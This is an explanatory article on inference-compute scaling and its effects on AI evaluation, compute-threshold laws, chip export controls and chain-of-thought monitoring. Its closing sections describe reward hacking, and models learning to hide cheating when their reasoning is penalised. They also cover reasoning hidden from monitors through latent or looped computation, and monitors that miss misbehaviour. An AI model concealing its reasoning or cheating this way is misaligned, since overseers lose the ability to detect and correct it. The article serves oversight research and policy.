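OpenAI's newest proposal would rely partly on a measure that leaves out inference compute. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base these limits on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

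A trained model's perplexity on a given text doesn't depend on how many tokens users later let it generate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to TechCrunch, as cited by InfoCom. The other evaluations would therefore have to account for inference compute, and someone would still have to decide how much of it to allow.

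### Choosing a budget

One way to choose a limit is to start from the score that would be dangerous. METR describes a measure of how much a model has to spend to reach a given score. Suppose a 50% success rate would be dangerous. The straight line in the example reaches that rate at about 660 million tokens. At the price of AISI's most expensive 50-million-token runs, just under $60, a run of that length would cost less than about $800, which an individual could afford. A company that stopped at 50 million tokens and recorded 30% would have classified the model as safe using a budget that many attackers could exceed.

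AISI now tests models at several token budgets and uses very large ones for the hardest tasks. It reports which tasks a model can solve at each budget and how reliably, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. These tests give the most direct evidence, but they don't show what a model could do above the largest budget tested.

AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still helps a model solve harder tasks. If performance has really plateaued, stopping there saves money and misses little, but a temporary pause can look the same. On The Last Ones, a test that stopped at 25 million tokens would have ended just before the first successes became possible. Evaluators should therefore try at least a few runs well beyond the apparent plateau, and repeat the check for each new model.

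Forecasting is the only affordable way to estimate what a model could do with a $10 million budget, but AISI still regards it as an open question whether cheaper runs can predict the results of expensive ones. Evaluators could test a forecasting method on older models by using only the low-budget results to predict high-budget results they already have. The errors would show how wide a range new forecasts should give.

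If missing a dangerous capability is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, the decision should depend on the upper end of that range. In the example with 20 runs at each budget, the central estimate of 41% is below a threshold of 50%, but the range extends to 70%, so the evaluators can't rule out that the model crosses the threshold. Similarly, OpenAI could not at first rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that Astra met the threshold only after further evaluations, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

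Companies also need to test again after release. If the price of tokens halves, the same money buys twice as many, which adds another 5.4 points in the example, and a better scaffold may add more. Between tests, monitoring can reveal what the tests missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes close monitoring of models that the company's own staff use.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access after a bad test result, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer therefore has to consider how much compute attackers could afford several years later.

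## What becomes of laws and export controls built on training compute?

The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which models their rules cover before anyone tests them, and early US export controls on chips focused on the features that matter most for training. Inference scaling weakens both approaches, because a model's abilities now depend partly on compute used after training.

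### Why regulators chose training compute

Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so one number reflects both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use it in large part because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Developers reserve chips before a training run, so they usually know in advance whether a model will cross a threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, and that governments can deny access to it because few companies make the chips. The Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present.

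| Law | Training compute | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ FLOP | none |
| California's SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over $500 million a year |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this status because of its capabilities. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026, and the July amendments to the Act left these duties in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

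The revenue tests in the American laws exempt start-ups and universities, but also a well-funded company that has trained a very capable model and hasn't started selling anything.

### What counts as training?

Reasoning models make training compute harder to count, because the attempts they generate during reinforcement learning are themselves inference. Two rules in the Commission's annex on counting compute seem to cover reinforcement learning, though the annex never mentions it by name. Developers must include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and any used to generate private synthetic data, even data they throw away. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. California's law mentions reinforcement learning by name.

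How much this adds depends on the model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, that makes 5.3 × 10¹⁰ tokens, each of which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and 6 to learn from. With 37 billion active parameters, the total is

8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (5.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

This is less than half a percent of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that *The Inference Gap* gives for R1's training. xAI seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, so counting reinforcement learning would roughly double that model's total.

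The EU count excludes some compute that makes a model more capable. A developer that distils a large model into a small one doesn't have to count the compute used to train the large one. It can also leave out the compute used to train reward models and to generate publicly available synthetic data. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large one without coming near the threshold.

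According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. By the estimate above, turning DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero took less than 2% of that amount. Another company could give an open-weight model similar reasoning training and stay far below the limit.

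### Ord's argument and The Inference Gap

Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that inference scaling could break training compute thresholds as an approach to governance. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord's rule of thumb treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute, so four such increases are worth 2.8, close to the three that separate 10²⁴ from 10²⁷. Nobody could afford 10,000 times the compute for every question, but someone might pay for it on a few important tasks.

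By October, Ord had softened this conclusion. He still thought inference scaling made the thresholds harder to use, but he didn't think regulators necessarily had to abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds. Inference scaling also tends to reach a plateau, although developers have been finding ways to delay it.

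*The Inference Gap* calls the same problem "threshold decoupling" and describes two related ones. A company may test a model at one inference budget and deploy it at a larger one, and outside auditors may be unable to see the model's written reasoning or to trust it. The main example of threshold decoupling is R1, which matched o1's reported performance with training compute well below the EU threshold. R1 shows that a strong model can be misclassified by a training compute threshold, but not that inference made up for the smaller amount of training compute. o1 also reasoned at length, and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so DeepSeek may just have trained its model more efficiently.

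The paper proposes three changes to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models:

- developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model;
- they would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget;
- they would log full chains of thought in high-risk uses, so that auditors could request them.

The second proposal is close to existing policy because, as Ord notes, the code already requires developers to account for inference compute. But these tests apply only to models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, and in most cases the threshold decides which models those are. The first proposal's limit on a single call doesn't limit an agent that makes a thousand calls, and a developer can't enforce any limit once people have downloaded the weights. *The Inference Gap* acknowledges the problem with open-weight models and suggests that their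 developers disclose the information in a model card instead.

### Do diminishing returns save the thresholds?

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla thinks training-compute thresholds are still useful, because his data for MIRI show that models with more training compute perform better and that the gains from extra tokens level off. If that pattern holds, training compute still limits what a model can do, however much its users spend on tokens.

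Suppose a developer stops training a model just short of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows what that model would need to match larger ones if 14 to 25 times more inference compute replaces ten times more training compute. The last column assumes the larger model uses 10,000 tokens on the task and the smaller one makes up the difference only by using more tokens.

| Training compute of the model to match | Extra inference compute | Tokens per task |
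|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 to 25 times | 140,000 to 250,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 200 to 600 times | 2 to 6 million |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | about 2,700 to 16,000 times | 27 to 160 million |

At $10 per million tokens, matching a model at the California threshold would cost at most $2.50 per task. Even the last row would cost no more than about $1,600, so money would rarely be the obstacle. The more likely obstacle is that the smaller model couldn't make use of so many tokens. The first row seems realistic for many tasks. The second is plausible for software and hacking, but not for tasks where extra tokens soon stop helping, such as the medical questions in HealthBench. There is little evidence that any model could reach the third.

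Ord's example also requires three steps of this kind, and his factor of 10,000 falls within the range in the last row. Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate therefore supports Ord's arithmetic. They disagree about how far that arithmetic can be extended, and Ruiloba Portilla's data can't resolve this because he used single benchmark runs, mostly in science and mathematics. He acknowledges that these leave out repeated attempts with a way to pick the best one. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked could use that method.

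The strength of his case also depends on what the threshold is for. EU law is concerned with models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission treats this as a standard that rises over time. Training compute still works fairly well for that purpose, because a developer with a 10²⁶ FLOP model can also use 14 times more inference and so regain the lead. But if the aim is to find every model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, it doesn't matter that a better model exists.

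More efficient training may be a bigger problem for the thresholds than inference scaling. If efficiency triples each year, as the older estimate suggests, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would match one that took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. The EU threshold dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law but had not committed to doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but not work on other criteria for systemic risk. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable but also exempt more models that could become dangerous with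 extra inference.

### Where else could the law draw the line?

Regulators could instead lower the threshold to leave room for inference scaling. To cover any model that could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model by using 1,000 times the inference compute, they would have to set the threshold between about 2 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the same exchange rate. The Commission's annex lists language models with only one or two billion parameters that took that much compute to train. Such small models seem unlikely to match a leading one just by writing more, so the exchange rate must stop holding at some point, and the law would cover many harmless models. MIRI has proposed even stricter limits, with a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and prior approval required above 10²², but as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

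Ord suggests combining a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models with a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to use long reasoning. Most new models now have such training, so the lower threshold would apply to most of them.

Rules on companies would avoid the need to classify each model. They could cover models used only internally, as well as new effort settings and agent systems built on an old model. Ord sees internal use as a reason to consider this approach, because EU oversight applies only to models that a company puts on the EU market. The revenue tests in California and New York are a step in this direction. But rules for large developers don't cover a criminal group that runs someone else's open-weight model with a large budget.

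Rules based on measured capability come closest to addressing the actual concern. Goemans (2026) argues in *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* that rules focused on the trained model become less effective as more progress comes from inference compute and better scaffolds. Testing the whole system would capture these gains. Ord notes that the EU could adopt a capability-based rule under its existing law, while California would have to change its own. However, testing at large inference budgets is expensive, and nobody can test a model before it exists. A sensible compromise is to use training compute as a first filter, so that regulators know early which models need expensive tests, and to also cover models that the filter misses if test results warrant it.

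*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any performance measure that regulators use. Ord objected to this in February 2025 because such a rule would regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. The same model could be above a regulatory threshold for one customer and below it for another.

A limit on the number of chips an organisation controls would be simpler, but it wouldn't prevent small, dangerous jobs. Generating a billion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, and eight of them running at a fifth of that speed could finish the job in about a day and a half. Governments could use rules on inference capacity to help track who can run a million agents, but not to find someone planning a single attack.

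### Open and stolen weights

Ord expects open-weight models to become somewhat less important if they need a lot of inference compute to perform well. They would be less attractive to ordinary users, and they would be less dangerous because anyone who downloaded one would still have to pay for the chips to run it. Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, also expects the need for inference compute to limit misuse for a while, since criminals would depend on a few large providers that can refuse to serve them.

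But Leicht warns that lawmakers might exempt open models on these grounds and be slow to change the law when costs fall. If a dangerous task takes $10,000 of inference compute today, and the price falls by a factor of five to ten each year, the task will cost between $100 and $400 in two years, and the weights will still be available.

The cost also protects people less when an attacker needs only a few answers. Ord accepts that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon could use far more compute on each question than a company could on each question from a customer, so more models would be good enough for the purpose. The sums needed for hacking are already small, as AISI's runs on Zero Energy showed.

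He makes a similar argument about stolen weights. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 billion to run for as many customers as a leading service has. A thief who stole the weights to offer a competing service would save only 9% of the total cost, while a spy agency that stole them to run $1 million worth of cyberattacks would save 99.9%.

An attacker who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's knowledge. A better model needs less inference compute for the same work. Developers still have good reason to protect their weights, especially from states, even if theft has become less useful to commercial rivals.

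### Expensive human-level systems

If developers reach human-level AI mainly by using more inference compute, the first such systems may cost more to run than people cost to employ. Ord thinks this would soften their initial impact, because a company could run far fewer copies on the same chips and customers would have little reason to replace their staff. Researchers could study the systems and governments could see what they do before they changed the economy.

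This period might not last long. If a system costs 100 times as much as a person and its price falls tenfold each year, it will cost the same as the person in two years. If the price falls fivefold each year, this would take a little under three years. The developer could also use its limited supply for the most valuable work, including research on cheaper models, which might shorten the period.

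Many jobs may have no such period. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 let models do longer tasks at a small, roughly constant fraction of human cost. If that continues, AI will already be cheaper than people when it becomes able to do their work. Ord's scenario is more likely for a few of the hardest problems, such as those OpenAI gave to thousands of agents at once. Ord acknowledges that "human-level" is a vague term, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

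### Unequal access

For a few years, $20 a month bought access to the best AI model available to the public. That ended when companies began charging more for versions that use more inference compute, which Ord thinks could create new inequality.

How much richer users gain from extra compute depends on the task. They gain nothing where performance has plateaued, but a great deal when a task needs a minimum amount of compute that only they can afford. Falling prices help poorer users catch up with today's best results, but by then richer users will be getting better ones.

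Leicht thinks the political effects may not depend on the actual size of the gap. People could easily come to believe that a small elite has kept the best AI for itself, and opponents of AI could use that belief to win support. He also expects governments to worry more about relying on other countries. A country without many data centres can download a good open-weight model but may not have enough compute to run it well, and it can't stockpile inference in case its suppliers cut it off.

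### Why inference favours different chips

A model's generation speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can fetch the active parameters from memory. If those parameters take up 50 gigabytes, an H100 can't generate more than about 67 tokens per second for one user, because it can fetch only 3.35 terabytes per second. Its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits, has much less arithmetic power but faster memory, so it can generate tokens faster for a single user.

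| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 67 |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 80 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 96 |

Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can fetch the parameters once and write a token for each user. With enough users, the H100 and H200 are much faster than the H20. Long chains of thought reduce this advantage, since the chip has to fetch a separate store of earlier text for each user.

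Inference is also easier to spread over many sites than pre-training. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on one model and have to exchange updates constantly, which is easiest in a single large data centre. Most inference tasks are independent, and a copy of a model may need only a few chips. Ord therefore expects that governments will learn less about AI from monitoring the largest data centres, and that export controls will do less to stop AI from spreading. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training, so developers could distribute part of their training too.

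### The H20 and the H200

The first US controls on AI chips for China, in October 2022, limited arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips. In October 2023, the government replaced the connection limit with a limit on arithmetic speed relative to chip size. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could sell the H20 in China.

In April 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. In July, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

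President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the US government. The Commerce Department had normally refused licences for such chips, but under a rule it issued in January 2026, it would consider applications case by case for chips below certain limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship no more than half as many to China as they sold at home. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained above the limits.

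An H200 generates text only 20% faster than an H20 when serving one user at a time, but it can be more than six times as fast for training or for serving many users with short texts. Allowing H200 sales was therefore a larger concession on training than on the kind of inference the H20 already did well.

### Should governments restrict inference chips?

Supporters of restrictions can point out that inference compute limits how many agents a country can run, which affects cyber operations and scientific research as well as work on AI itself. Inference chips are also useful for training reasoning models, since reinforcement learning requires enormous numbers of attempts. The US has restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China since December 2024, and China can't easily replace them because fast memory is hard to make.

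Opponents argue that the restrictions cost American companies revenue and encourage China to develop its own chips. Leicht's point about sovereignty supports the second claim, since a country that could lose access at any time has good reason to build its own supply. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and smuggled chips are easier to use when they don't all have to be in one place. Most inference is for ordinary uses such as programming and customer service, and chip controls can't separate these from military uses.

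Because returns on inference are logarithmic, controls on inference chips are more likely to slow the widespread use of AI than to prevent a determined government from carrying out its most important cyberattacks. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a country with half the compute could complete just as many tasks and score only 3 points lower on each, or keep its score and complete half as many. If it used most of its chips on a few important targets, it would lose almost nothing on those.

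## Does written reasoning make these models easier to oversee?

A reasoning model does much of its work in text that people can read. When o1 and o3 came out, some AI safety researchers welcomed this because a reader might spot a harmful plan before the model acted on it, but they said developers had to keep the reasoning in ordinary language. Investigators learned much of what they know about the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' chains of thought, according to *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* in Understanding AI.

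### Why hard tasks have to go through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. The chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory.

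Suppose a network has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a task takes 10,000 steps that each depend on the one before. One pass covers at most 100 steps, so the model has to carry its results forward through text about 100 times.

This shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but not that people can understand it. In principle, a model could use words to mean something different from what people mean by them. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pre-training on human writing gives them a strong tendency to use language as people do.

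The argument also applies only to harms that require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question. Even on a hard task, the model may write out only the harmless part of its reasoning.

On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning although they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Monitors can catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, but finding no such remarks is weak evidence that a model is safe, because it could have done the same reasoning without writing it down.

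### Monitoring billions of tokens

OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. One person working full-time and reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 years to read them, at three quarters of a word per token. Developers therefore use other models as monitors, which also takes inference compute. A monitor with a tenth of the agent's active parameters adds about 10% to the inference compute if it reads everything once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors all the work the model does with tools for outside customers, at "significant compute cost".

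OpenAI's December 2025 *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading chains of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of harmless cases scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

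The same monitor can raise many false alarms despite its high score. If 100 of 100,000 agent runs involve misbehaviour, it flags 90 of them along with about 5,000 harmless runs, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful when responding to a flag takes little effort, such as having the model retry the step. It is much less useful if an expert must review every flag.

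### Does the text produce the answer?

A model asked to multiply two six-digit numbers may write out partial products and add them up. If someone changes a digit in one of those products, the final answer will probably change too, which shows that the model was using the text. A model asked for the capital of France may write three sentences about French geography, but it will answer "Paris" whatever those sentences contain, so the written reasoning doesn't cause the answer.

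Korbak and colleagues suggest this kind of test, in which researchers alter a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes to match. A model may notice the alteration and correct it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect. If the answer does change, the text influenced it, but so may have other factors that the text left out.

Another test looks for missing influences. Researchers put a misleading hint in a question, find the cases where it affected the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are often incomplete, and cite, among other evidence, Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran a test with hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer:

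| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and visible answer | 32.3% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that could read the chain of thought could find the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for one that saw only the answer. This is good evidence that the chain of thought contains information missing from the answer. But even a perfect reader would have missed about one case in eight. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint, so the average may not apply to any particular system.

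The usual reply is that these tests are too easy. A model can follow a hint without writing out its reasoning, so the tests measure whether it tends to mention the hint rather than whether it needs to write its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of earlier tests, most of which used simple questions and answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites research by Emmons and colleagues showing that when tasks are hard enough, the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation and reveals how the model works.

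The reply is convincing for long calculations and plans, but less so for the reasons behind them. An agent may have to write out hundreds of steps to complete a programming job, but it needs hardly any reasoning to choose one software library over another because a hint favoured it. The text could contain enough detail to reproduce the program and still not mention the hint.

### Training for tidy reasoning

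Ordinary RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a model gains nothing directly by making its chain of thought look good. That makes the text more trustworthy, but the reward also does nothing to keep it readable. R1-Zero, an early example, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a language reward for R1, which made the text easier to read but not necessarily more complete.

Rewarding models for harmless-looking reasoning is riskier. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and instead led models to hide their intent. Suppose, for example, that an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.4, while cheating earns 1. A penalty of 0.7 for mentioning the cheating reduces the reward for open cheating to 0.3, below that of honest work. But cheating without mentioning it still earns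 1, so training favours hidden cheating.

Developers can also train a model to change its written reasoning without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues mention penalties for length, which might lead a model to skip important steps. Rewards for polite, harmless answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. If raters can see a model's chain of thought, their ratings may teach later models to write reasoning that people like. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing chains of thought to users, because users could report problems, but companies might then train models to write reasoning that looks safe.

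OpenAI has also accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. The company investigated and concluded that this probably did not substantially affect how easy the models were to monitor. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

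### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. When it chooses the next token, it reduces that list to one item from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice can carry at most about 17 bits of information. A list of 8,000 16-bit numbers can store 128,000 bits, although the model may not make good use of them all.

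In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into the network instead of turning them into words, so it can continue reasoning without writing any of it down. Korbak and colleagues warn that such a model might never need to put its thoughts into language, and would lose the safety advantage of a readable chain of thought.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, does this to a lesser extent. It sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and runs those layers again before it produces a token. In an example from Understanding AI, a 100-layer network that runs its layers twice reasons nearly as well as a 200-layer network and needs less memory.

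Looping is also a form of inference scaling that a token budget doesn't measure. Running every layer twice roughly doubles the compute per token, however short the chain of thought is. Companies still have a commercial reason to do it. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Since every loop takes compute, savings that large have to come from a smaller network or fewer tokens.

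### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model uses recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

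In the earlier example of a 10,000-step task, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 would cut the number of times the model has to use text from about 100 to about 50. That supports Pachocki's view that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long tasks. The limit on depth is less reassuring for short tasks, because a model may no longer need any text to complete them. Understanding AI quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded 20% of the time, for example, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

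It isn't clear how much of this comes from looping. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture, and his company's later research partly supports him. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written working when their base model predicts text more accurately, and after some architecture changes. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

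Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

### Can a model shape its own reasoning?

Monitoring also becomes less reliable if a model can control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". A study by researchers from OpenAI and several universities had given more than 13 models instructions about their chains of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models followed these instructions less than 10% of the time, while they could control their final answers in 38% to 69% of cases. Longer reasoning made control harder, which suggests that a larger inference budget can improve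 oversight as well as performance.

That reassuring result did not last long. OpenAI's overview says Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even harder to monitor in some tests.

OpenAI's two studies also differ on how training affects models' control over their reasoning. In the first, RLVR reduced it more than tenfold. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase that control. The effect may depend on the model or the kind of training, so developers can't assume that more RLVR will keep the text readable.

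### Can reasoning make the model itself safer?

A model that reasons before it answers also has more opportunity to check a request against its safety rules. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, the model can consider whether the person wants to avoid an accident or cause one, and which details would help with each. But more reasoning doesn't always make answers safer. On the questions about being switched off, it had opposite effects on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

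Training a model to reason about its rules could also make its written reasoning less faithful to its actual reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that rewarding good reasoning steps could make models much safer. But the same training could teach a model to write the expected safety reasoning without using it to decide.

Astra shows that a model's behaviour can appear to improve while its reasoning becomes harder to read. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't attribute this decrease to reasoning about rules. If the monitoring relied partly on chains of thought, some of the decrease could come from missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. A monitor that caught 90% of one model's misbehaviour and 45% of another's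 would produce the same halving even if both models behaved equally badly.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how easily they can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now discuss monitorability in their system cards. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that under the EU's code of practice, developers file such reports with the AI Office.

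Developers may also be able to restore some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra round of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information, which is

uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought.

If a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A chain of thought provides between 0 and 2 bits, reaching 2 if a reader can use it to predict the answer every time. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids directly rewarding text that looks innocent. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less readable, and in models they had not altered.

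However, a chain of thought that only stated the answer would also score perfectly on this measure, because a reader could predict the answer from it without learning why the model chose it. More informative text can therefore help a monitor anticipate harmful output, but further tests are needed to show whether it also reveals the influences that models now leave out.

Researchers who wrote the 2025 paper together now disagree about how much readability developers may give up. Pachocki, one of them, says that preserving it is a core goal of OpenAI's research. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of his co-authors, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety there. They argue that companies that rely on monitoring should not adopt changes that weaken it further, and they believe they were dismissed for raising this concern. OpenAI says that they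 mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns.

The paper allows compromises, such as accepting slightly less readable reasoning in return for a much safer model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, another of its authors, has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. The standard could limit the length of the tasks a model can complete without writing anything down, measured by how long they take a human. Without writing anything down, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human about three minutes. Limiting network depth alone would not be enough, because models can also get better at unwritten reasoning in other ways.
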